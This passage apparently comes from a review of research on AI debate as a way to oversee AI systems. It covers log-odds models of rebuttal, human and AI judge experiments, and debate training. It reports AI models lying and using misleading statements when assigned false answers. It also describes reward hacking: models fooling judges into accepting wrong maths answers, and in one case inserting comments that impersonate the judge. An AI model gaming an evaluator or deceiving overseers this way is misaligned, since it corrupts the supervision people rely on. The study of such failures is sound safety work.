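An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a judge is undecided between two answers, so the odds of picking the true one are 1 to 1 and the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are 0. A true case raises the log-odds by 1, which gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of picking the true answer. A false case lowers the log-odds by 1. If the judge hears both cases, their effects add up to 0.

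| What the judge hears | Log-odds | Chance of picking the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| The true case alone | +1 | 73% |
| The false case alone | −1 | 27% |
| Both cases, no rebuttal | 1 − 1 = 0 | 50% |
| Both, and rebuttal removes 60% of the false case and 20% of the true one | 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 | 60% |
| Both, and rebuttal removes 20% of the false case and 60% of the true one | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | 40% |

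A study with one speaker can measure the 73% and the 27%, but not whether debate would bring this judge to 60% or to 40%.

Let *s* be the strength of each case, *f* the share of the false case that rebuttal removes, and *t* the share of the true case that it removes. The judge's final log-odds are

*s*(1 − *t*) − *s*(1 − *f*) = *s*(*f* − *t*).

So when the two cases are equally persuasive, the contest claim depends only on whether *f* is larger than *t*, that is, whether lies are easier to rebut than truths.

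The strength *s* changes the size of the result but not its direction. If each case moved the judge by 3 instead of 1, accuracy would be 77% with the favourable rebuttals and 23% with the unfavourable ones. Very persuasive AI could therefore make debate work better or worse. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models write several versions of an argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard one speaker and more accurate when they heard two opposing speakers.

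The strengths matter more when they are unequal. If the false case had a strength of 1.5 and the true case 1, the favourable rebuttals would still leave the judge's accuracy at 55%. The false case would have to be twice as strong as the true one for accuracy to fall to 50%. If the true case had a strength of 1.5 and the false case 1, the unfavourable rebuttals would leave accuracy at 45%, so the listener claim would hold and the contest claim would fail.

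Real judges may not add and subtract like this. A judge who catches one lie may stop believing anything else the debater says, which is how Irving and colleagues want judges to behave. One exposed lie would then discredit the whole false case, but an honest debater who made a careless mistake would lose the judge's trust in the same way.

An AI system labelled what the speakers did in 3,563 of the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected. Models made a false statement in 94% of conversations when defending a false answer, and in 7% when defending a true one. This suggests that an opponent of a model defending a false answer would nearly always have had a false statement to refute. Speakers misled people without also saying something false in only 1.4% of conversations, though this may be an undercount, because human labellers often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

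The false statements in support of true answers were mostly wrong details. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother. GPT-5, arguing for the correct answer, repeatedly got Mount Everest's height on the model wrong, in one case giving 0.15 millimetres instead of about 0.04. A dishonest opponent could have correctly attacked that figure.

The listeners did little of what an opponent would do. Only half asked probing questions and 31% openly disagreed with the speaker, although in some conversations the speaker was defending the listener's own answer.

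### How close a later correction comes

The closest thing to a rebuttal in these studies is the correction that Costello and colleagues gave people after an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory to them. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by about 140% of the amount the promotion had raised it. GPT-4o gave all the corrections, even in the experiment where newer models had done the persuading, so a weaker model could reverse the effect of stronger ones.

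This looks like a very high value of *f*, but it isn't a clean measurement. A rebuttal that only cancelled the false case would have returned people's belief in the theory to its starting level. Their belief fell below that level, so the correction must have done something more, such as giving people new arguments against the theory or making them distrust it because an AI had lied to support it.

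The corrector also had help that a debater wouldn't get. Participants already knew which AI to distrust, whereas a judge hears two debaters accuse each other and has to work out which one is right. The first AI also had no chance to reply, while a dishonest debater could defend its claim, accuse the corrector of lying or move to another argument.

The first AI also had no reason to choose lies that would be hard to rebut. In the fourth experiment, 89% of the supporting claims that Gemini made for the conspiracy theories were false, as were 82% of Grok's. An AI that expected an opponent might rely on true but misleading facts instead. Costello and colleagues found that this could still persuade people. Only 41% of Claude's supporting claims were false, yet it raised belief the most. The corrector's job was to rebut false claims, so it would have been less useful against a case made of true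 ones.

The larger gap is that nobody measured *t*. The correction that followed debunking in the fourth experiment doesn't measure it, because the corrector was only looking for false statements. It wasn't trying to refute the true conclusion, and it wasn't allowed to lie. Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking bots may have an advantage when competing with bots that promote conspiracies, because people were more willing to post against a theory than for it, but none of their experiments had the two kinds of bot argue with each other.

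Other researchers have come closer to measuring both quantities. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one human-written argument for each answer and no rebuttals. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, which matches the 50% row of the table. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team added a rebuttal to each argument, and accuracy still didn't improve. In the illustration, that would mean *f* and *t* were about equal.

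However, Parrish and colleagues paid writers a larger bonus for winning with the wrong answer, because they considered correct answers harder to argue against. The extra pay may have narrowed the gap that the contest claim predicts. Judges could also look at the story for a limited time, so they had less to learn from the arguments.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers more encouraging evidence from AI judges. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, adding a critic reduced how often the judge accepted a wrong answer by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. This would be expected if *f* were larger than *t*. But the critics in that experiment could agree with the answer, so, unlike a dishonest debater, they never had to attack an answer they thought was right.

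An experiment to measure both quantities would have to randomly assign judges to hear either case alone, either case followed by a rebuttal, both cases without rebuttals, or both with them. The rebutters would need equal ability and equal freedom to lie, and nobody would be allowed to tell the judges whom to trust. About 200 independent verdicts would usually be enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from chance. Jones and colleagues call for a similar experiment that would test Khan's debate format on factual questions like those in their own study.

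They also point out that the true answer in their study was always the one the AI would have given if asked neutrally, so any advantage for truth could have been an advantage for the answer the AI already favoured. Such an experiment would therefore need to include questions that the debaters get wrong. The results for people give a hint of what might happen, since those who had to argue for a true answer they had originally rejected succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 55% for those who had been right from the start.

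### Best play under the rules

A false case could convince 99 listeners out of 100 and still lose every debate to a one-sentence reply. So its success without an opponent can't refute the winning-strategy claim, which is about the best possible play. A false case that persuades nobody even when unopposed doesn't support the claim either, because a different false case might be unbeatable.

How often honesty wins also depends on the rules. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest program won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When the liar could win with any wrong digit and change its lie during the game, the honest program won on 74.4%. Both versions used the same judge and six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. A conversation with one speaker has no counterpart to this rule, so it can't be used to measure the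 rule's effect.

Irving and colleagues write that if the honest player won against *any* liar, this would show that honesty is the best strategy. To test the winning-strategy claim, researchers would therefore have to fix the rules and give skilled people or AI systems every incentive to find a dishonest strategy that no honest reply can beat. OpenAI attempted this in 2020 when it searched for skilled deceivers. For the stronger form of the claim, researchers would also have to record how much computation each side used. Failed attacks would make the claim more plausible but wouldn't prove it, since a single unbeatable lie would refute it.

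### What the reward produces

Most of the persuasion studies told an already trained model which side to argue. Their results show what the model can do when instructed, but the claim about debate training concerns what a model learns to do when rewarded for winning debates. How well a model defends a falsehood on request doesn't show whether it would defend one when free to pick its answer, as it is in the 2018 debate game.

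The closest evidence comes from the political study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where selecting replies for predicted persuasiveness made models slightly less accurate. That is a good reason not to reward an AI simply for convincing people. Irving and colleagues shared this worry and titled one section of their paper "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" As a safeguard, they proposed an opponent who can take the reward away by exposing a lie, and the political study had no such opponent.

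To test the training claim, researchers would have to let models choose their answers and reward them based on a judge's verdicts in two-sided debates. They would then check whether the answers became more accurate as the models got better at winning. Comparing these models with a second group trained with the same judge but no opponent would show how much the opponent contributed.

### When the opponent fails

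Single-speaker studies become directly relevant when one debater fails to oppose the other. Suppose the honest debater presents its case but never rebuts the false one, while the liar removes 20% of the true case. The judge's log-odds are then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and accuracy is 45%. If the honest debater says nothing, accuracy falls to 27%, the same as when the judge hears only the false case. It could be even lower if the debaters collude and argue for the same falsehood.

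An opponent can fail without meaning to. Khan and colleagues reviewed every wrong verdict by their human judges, who had to answer questions about stories they couldn't read. They found that in 67% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its evidence poorly, and in 26% it hadn't adequately answered its opponent. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after conversations with a single speaker, the judge couldn't get the speaker to reveal the evidence against its answer. A second debater can supply that evidence, but only if it picks the right passage.

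Obfuscated arguments would have the same effect even with a capable opponent. If nobody can find the flaw in the false case, rebuttal does little to weaken it, and the judge has to rely on how persuasive each side sounds.

Designers can also use persuasion studies to identify weaknesses a dishonest debater might exploit. In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, opening with flattery was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success, and making misleading statements with about 1.5 times the odds. These are only correlations, since nobody assigned the tactics at random. Flattery is hard to rebut, but both debaters can use it, so its effects should roughly cancel out. Misleading statements are more worrying because they mostly help one side. Models used them in 68% of conversations when defending a false answer and in 5% when defending a true one.

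How far an AI can move people's beliefs also depends on the topic. Costello and colleagues estimated how far apart an AI could push beliefs by promoting a theory or debunking it. The gap was 39 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18 for theories about Area 51, a secretive American military base. A designer can learn from this which topics judges are easiest to move on, but not whether a debate would move them towards the truth.

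Finally, the opponent may be present only during training. If the trained model then answers questions without a debate, the user hears from only one speaker. If training failed to make the model honest, the user would be in much the same position as the participants in the persuasion studies.

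## Experiments in which one side defends the true answer and the other a false one

The contest claim is that a judge who hears equally able debaters on both sides will favour the true answer. To test it, researchers use questions whose answers they already know and count how often the judge picks the true one. Guessing would give 50%. A judge who does better may have known the answer already, so researchers also need to know how the judge would have done without the debate. They have measured this in several ways, and the choice of method can change the result.

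### From digits to short stories

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters and the judge were all programs. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the judge saw six pixels of the image and 85.2% when it saw four. Without debaters, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four.

This comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels but between only two when it saw a debate. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the gain from debate was only about 12 to 15 percentage points, instead of 30 to 37.

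Parrish and colleagues used human judges in two 2022 studies, with questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Written arguments didn't help the judges in either study, but short passages that a person had picked out of the text did help in the first.

### Stories that the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues also used QuALITY, but their judges couldn't see the story at all. The debaters had the full text, usually around 5,000 words of science fiction, and could reveal short passages that the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, and could then stop or accept a small penalty to continue.

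Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, where the judge questions a single expert who defends the true answer half the time. This has since become the standard comparison. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, so the judge can read as much per round in both conditions. A judge who always or never believes the consultant will score about 50%. Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval.

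Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story and the verified quotes but used AI debaters throughout. For every argument, they used the most persuasive of 16 drafts. In the human part of the final test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table shows how often judges were right in each study.

| Year | Judges | Experts | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
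| 2023 | People | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| 2024 | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024 | AI models | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 50% for 2023 is an inference from the judges' opening estimates, which lay between 45% and 55% in nine debates out of ten.

When the experts were human, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four for consultancies, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can rely on a claim if the opponent has had a chance to attack it and hasn't, whereas a consultant has to prove everything.

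GPT-4 debaters gave no such improvement. They often repeated quotes, and judges thought they answered each other's arguments less well. GPT-4 was also bad at defending false answers, so having an opponent to challenge it added little. When it argued alone as a consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it was defending the false one, and only 74% of the time if it was defending the true one.

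By 2024 the models were better debaters. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of AI debaters and found that each did better when it defended the true answer. This advantage was larger for the debaters that won more often overall. They concluded that, in these debates, telling the truth is easier than lying.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tested whether debate still worked without a hidden text, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges, on tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and the results on the other tasks were mixed.

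### Why honest debaters lost

Better debaters may help when judges choose the wrong answer because the honest debater argued badly, but they may not help when judges ignore a correct rebuttal. Michael et al. and Khan et al. read the debates that human judges got wrong and recorded why. A single debate could have several causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | 2023, human debaters | 2024, AI debaters |
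|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |

The honest debater was usually at fault for wrong verdicts in 2024, while the blame was more evenly divided in 2023. A third of the wrong verdicts in 2023 came from judges who stopped after one round, or immediately after changing their minds, so neither debater could respond to their final reasoning. A rule requiring one more round might have prevented some of these. The 2023 percentages are rough because there were only about two dozen wrong verdicts.

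Kenton and colleagues' logic problems showed the opposite pattern, with the judge usually at fault. This makes sense because the hard part of a debate about a hidden story is finding the right passage, which almost anyone can understand once they see it. The judge of a logic problem can already see everything but still has to reason correctly.

All three analyses cover only debates that the honest side lost, so they can't show how often an honest debater won because its opponent missed a better lie. Michael and colleagues say this is hard to find out, because somebody would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

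### Claims about COVID-19

The judges in these story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer, but people who supervise AI systems will often have opinions already. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had strong views. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

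The 68 judges were Americans, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. They said whether a claim was true, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. The AI had relevant sources to cite whichever side it argued, and the judges could ask questions. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
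|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. They emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for the mainstream group (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could be due to chance). This difference arose because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate.

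Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who says "50%" every time scores 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

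The researchers also used GPT-4o as the judge. It was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as the human judges. When it played one of the human participants, with that person's background and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 78.5% if the debaters knew about the role and 77.3% if they didn't. It isn't clear why playing a less accurate judge should help.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

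In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger project with 507 human participants, the same one that tested juries. Its questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion. For each question, participants chose between a true statement and a false one. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy as a consultant, before choosing again.

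The researchers hid no text from the judges, gave the debaters no tool for proving that a quotation was genuine, and told participants not to look anything up. In this respect, the experiment is closer than the story experiments to a real case in which the AI simply knows more than the judge.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce. But the consultants raised people's confidence by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points for the debates.

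The 16-point rise is statistically clear, but the final accuracy of 57.6% doesn't rule out guessing, because with 92 people the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, partly because more of its members held a false general belief about the topic. The two groups finished only 9 points apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

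Debate didn't fully overcome those false beliefs. People who began with a false belief, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, went from 20% to 44.4%, while those who began with a true one went from 61.7% to 70.2%. In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial flights in 1976. Its opponent denied that such aircraft had worked, and a judge who had never heard of Concorde had no way to check which debater was right.

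In another test, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question they had read about. This might mean that people learned something about the topic, not just which debater to believe, but the result wasn't clearly better than chance.

### Fewer right answers lost

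Debate can help judges give up wrong answers or keep right ones, and overall accuracy doesn't separate the two effects. The following counts are calculated from the published percentages in the two recent human experiments. The COVID-19 counts are for judges with mainstream views.

| Experiment | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
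| COVID-19, consultancy | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |
| Ten technologies, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Ten technologies, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected wrong answers about as often as consultancy did. Its advantage came almost entirely from judges who started with the right answer, who were much less likely to abandon it after a debate than after a consultancy. In the technology experiment, consultants changed judges' minds just as readily in either direction, while debates changed them mainly towards the truth. This also makes it unlikely that the debate group improved only because it happened to start with a low score, since judges who were guessing afresh would have abandoned right answers as often as wrong ones.

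The pattern fits the contest claim well. The false case lost most of its power to mislead when an opponent answered it, but the true case also lost some of its power to persuade. In the COVID-19 experiment, consultants arguing for the truth corrected 78% of mainstream judges' wrong first answers, whereas debates corrected only 43%. A judge who could somehow be sure that a consultant was honest would do better without the debate.

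Sceptical judges are an exception. Rahman and colleagues found no clear difference between debate and consultancy in how these judges changed their minds.

### AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the technology debates to AI judges. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could not improve their accuracy as much.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
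|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically clear, but all three small models at the bottom of the table got worse.

At least part of the reason is that the order of the arguments affected the small models' judgments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true argument came first and 42.4% when it came second, and Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time. A dishonest debater who could choose to speak first would therefore persuade both judges more often than not.

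To test AI judges that start out wrong, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false general belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of these judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, which means it gave up most of the right answers it still had after reading an honest debater defend them. This looks worse for the contest claim than the small average changes do. It may not reflect persuasion, though, because the researchers told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds for good reasons. A judge that stayed in character may just have been following the first instruction.

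Carro and colleagues think debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. That would explain why people gained more than AI models did here, and why the AI judges in 2024 gained so much from debates about a story they hadn't read.

### A result about juries

Carro and colleagues had juries of AI judges discuss the case after the debate was over. When the juries were made up of copies of one model, outvoted judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers write that this result "could challenge the premise" that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

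This experiment doesn't test the contest claim. The jurors weren't debaters, and nobody rewarded them for exposing each other's mistakes. Each defended an assigned belief, and a juror in the minority was outnumbered as well as having to answer opposing arguments. Carro and colleagues conclude that being in the majority mattered more than being right. They also mention that the jurors with false beliefs may simply have held on to them more firmly.

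The statistical evidence is also weak. In three-judge juries that didn't have to agree, outvoted judges switched away from the truth 29.3% of the time and towards it 21.1% of the time. After a correction for the number of tests the researchers ran, the difference isn't clear evidence of an effect. The result is a good reason not to let copies of one model deliberate, but it provides little evidence about debate.

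### Quotes that nobody can fake

Several features of these experiments could make truth look easier to defend than it is. The most important is the tool that verifies quotations. Because of it, a dishonest debater in the story experiments can misinterpret a passage but can't invent one. Khan and colleagues say that without the tool, the dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the false answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell.

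They tested how much the quotation tool mattered by having the same AI judge decide three kinds of debate. Accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore made the judge less accurate. Similarly, in Parrish and colleagues' first study, selected passages helped the judges but arguments didn't.

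Human judges were also more accurate when debaters could offer better evidence. They were right 84% to 88% of the time after debates between good debaters with verified quotes, 70% when the debaters could cite sources, and 58% when the debaters could offer only their own arguments. The questions, judges and debaters all differed, so the comparison only hints that the evidence, rather than the debate itself, explains part of the accuracy in the best results.

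It is fair for experiments to give the judge verified evidence, because people who use debate in practice can also check evidence, for example by running a computer program or reading a clause in a contract. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on evidence of this kind. They also admit that a model may know things it can't cite. It is harder to say how the story experiments apply to that knowledge.

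### Models that argue better for what they believe

The contest claim is about equally able debaters, but two copies of one model can be unequal in a debate because the model can be better at honesty than at lying. Developers train models to be truthful, and Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a false answer. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting the instructions and choosing the most plausible wrong answers. Some of truth's advantage in the tournament may still have come from training in truthfulness, and that part would disappear with a model that had learned to deceive.

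Carro and colleagues tried to separate truth from belief in a 2025 experiment that used 145 questions with no agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their opinions several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four won more often when defending their own opinion.

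Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. It also fits their worry that a debater who sincerely believes a false answer could argue as well as one defending the truth.

A simpler possible explanation for the result is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 84% of the time, whichever debater argued for it, and the researchers acknowledge that its own opinions probably mattered a great deal. Models often share moral views, so a model defending its own opinion may have been arguing for one the judge already held.

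There is also evidence against the idea that models argue better for what they believe. When GPT-5 compared single arguments without being told the opinion of the model that wrote them, it preferred those that went against that model's opinion, rating them clearer and more relevant, with more evidence. Carro and colleagues speculate that defending an unfamiliar position takes more effort, as lying does for people, and that this effort improves the argument.

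The experiment also exposed a flaw in some earlier debate formats, in which one debater spoke after the other in every round. The second speaker won far more than half of the debates in nearly every pairing of models. Most recent experiments have both debaters write at the same time and then present their arguments in both orders.

Human debaters provide the best evidence that truth's advantage isn't only due to debaters lying badly. When Michael and colleagues' participants acted as consultants, arguing without an opponent, they persuaded the judge of a false answer 40% of the time, so they could lie well. They still usually lost when they defended false answers against an opponent. The dishonest side also often took longer to write its speeches, and the software held back both sides' speeches until both were ready so that the judge wouldn't notice.

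### Compared with what?

Debate nearly always beats consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because its experts defend the wrong answer half the time.

The COVID-19 experiment shows how much this matters. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was defending the truth and 37% when it wasn't. If a consultant is right in a fraction *p* of cases and judges react to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

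0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*).

With a single adviser who is right with probability *p*, judges' accuracy is about 60% at *p* = 0.5, the figure that Rahman and colleagues reported. It rises to 70% at *p* = 0.7, the same as with debate, and to 79% at *p* = 0.9. So judges would do better with a single adviser than with a debate if the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time.

Consultancy is still a useful comparison because researchers developed debate for models that may have learned to deceive their supervisors, and nobody can assume that such a model is right 90% of the time. The comparison shows how much an opponent protects the judge in that case, but it doesn't show that debate is better than asking an AI system that is usually honest.

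Compared with judges' accuracy without a debate, a more demanding baseline, debate added 28 percentage points for human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, 16 in the experiment on the ten technologies and 7 in the one on COVID-19. Even these figures aren't strictly comparable, because Khan and colleagues' unaided judges answered a separate batch of questions, since nobody could judge the same question twice, while the other two experiments asked the same people before and after the debate.

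### When the AI is far ahead

None of these experiments used AI systems far more capable than people in general. The debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't, or knew more facts. Carro and colleagues suggest, based on Kenton and colleagues' results and their own, that debate may work best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate. A judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a much less capable one can't follow the argument. The results with human judges don't fit this neatly, because people were probably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than any of the larger AI judges were, and they gained more.

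Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap in ability grows. They treated supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI system, and measured the ability of both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one it loses. They fitted curves to models' results in four such games, including a debate.

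At that gap, they estimated that supervision through debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even with the best chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next. The other three games came out between 9% and 14%, and success rates in all four fell as the gap grew. Even debate would fail about half the time, which is too often to rely on safely. The estimate also depends on extending the fitted curves to untested systems.

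### Where the contest claim stands

Human judges who hear both sides usually favour the true answer if the debaters can support their arguments with evidence the judges have reason to trust. Several experiments support this, with human and AI debaters arguing about fiction or a controversial subject. The clearest benefit is that an opponent stops a dishonest debater from talking judges out of correct answers they already hold.

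The evidence for the claim is much weaker when judges have only the debaters' statements to rely on. The one recent human experiment of this kind found a real improvement in judges' accuracy, but it didn't show that they ended up doing better than chance. The claim fails for the smallest AI judges, at least on the questions Carro and colleagues used, because these models responded more to the order of the arguments than to their content.

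No experiment has yet combined the conditions that matter most for supervising advanced AI: questions that take long reasoning to answer, no hidden text, and a liar as skilled as its honest opponent. The liars in these studies also worked from instructions, usually with a few drafts to choose from, and could not practise against a particular judge to learn what it would believe.

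## What happens when models are trained to win debates

The training claim is that learning to win debates makes a model's answers truer. Debates between models that have finished training can't test this claim, because those models argue with the habits they already have. Training repeats the debate many thousands of times and makes the model more likely to do whatever won. Suppose a model uses a trick in one response out of 1,000, and the trick always fools the judge. A test of 100 debates has about a 90% chance of missing the trick, but training can make it the model's normal way of arguing. The debaters also adapt to each other, so a trick may stop working once the opponent learns to expose it. The training claim holds only if opponents learn to expose tricks about as fast as debaters find them.

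### Training against a judge with no opponent

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems. A larger model judged each solution without seeing the right answer, and its judgment set the reward. With one judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that were accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With another judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% and accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

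The wrong solutions often looked normal. In one, a model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. One of the best judges accepted it. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were harder to fool, but even the best ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers.

Training models to win debates did not improve average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. The larger model still had room to improve, since its accuracy rose by 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for right answers instead. The smaller model showed no clear gain with either kind of reward.

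### Early self-play on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from debate training, after an attempt in 2023 had found none. Two copies of a small model debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's answer.

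The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. Training consultants, who argued alone, did not produce a similar gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves.

Letting debaters refute each other seems to have made little difference. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two opposing consultants who never saw each other's arguments. The researchers also assigned the sides, so half of the debaters had to defend a false answer. The experiment therefore shows that training can make debates more informative, but not that it makes a model's own answers more accurate.

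### Google DeepMind's training runs

Researchers at Google DeepMind let the model choose its answers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model acts as the judge and its verdicts determine the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes to earn reward instead of doing the task well.

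The task was competition mathematics. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Each debate had four steps:

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
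2. Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, writes a short critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight separate times whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight votes she wins, and Bob's is the rest. If she wins six, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

The baseline had no Bob, and the judge read only Alice's solution. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with an answer checker in place of the judge.

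They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right answers and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of them and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge scores 0.53. If Alice then learns to fool the judge, so that it accepts 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones, its score drops to 0.15, even though 71% of its verdicts are still correct.

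| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only Alice's solution | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stays level |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | Stays level |

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge became steadily less reliable. She learned to declare problems flawed and to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. Such comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

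With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and didn't decline.

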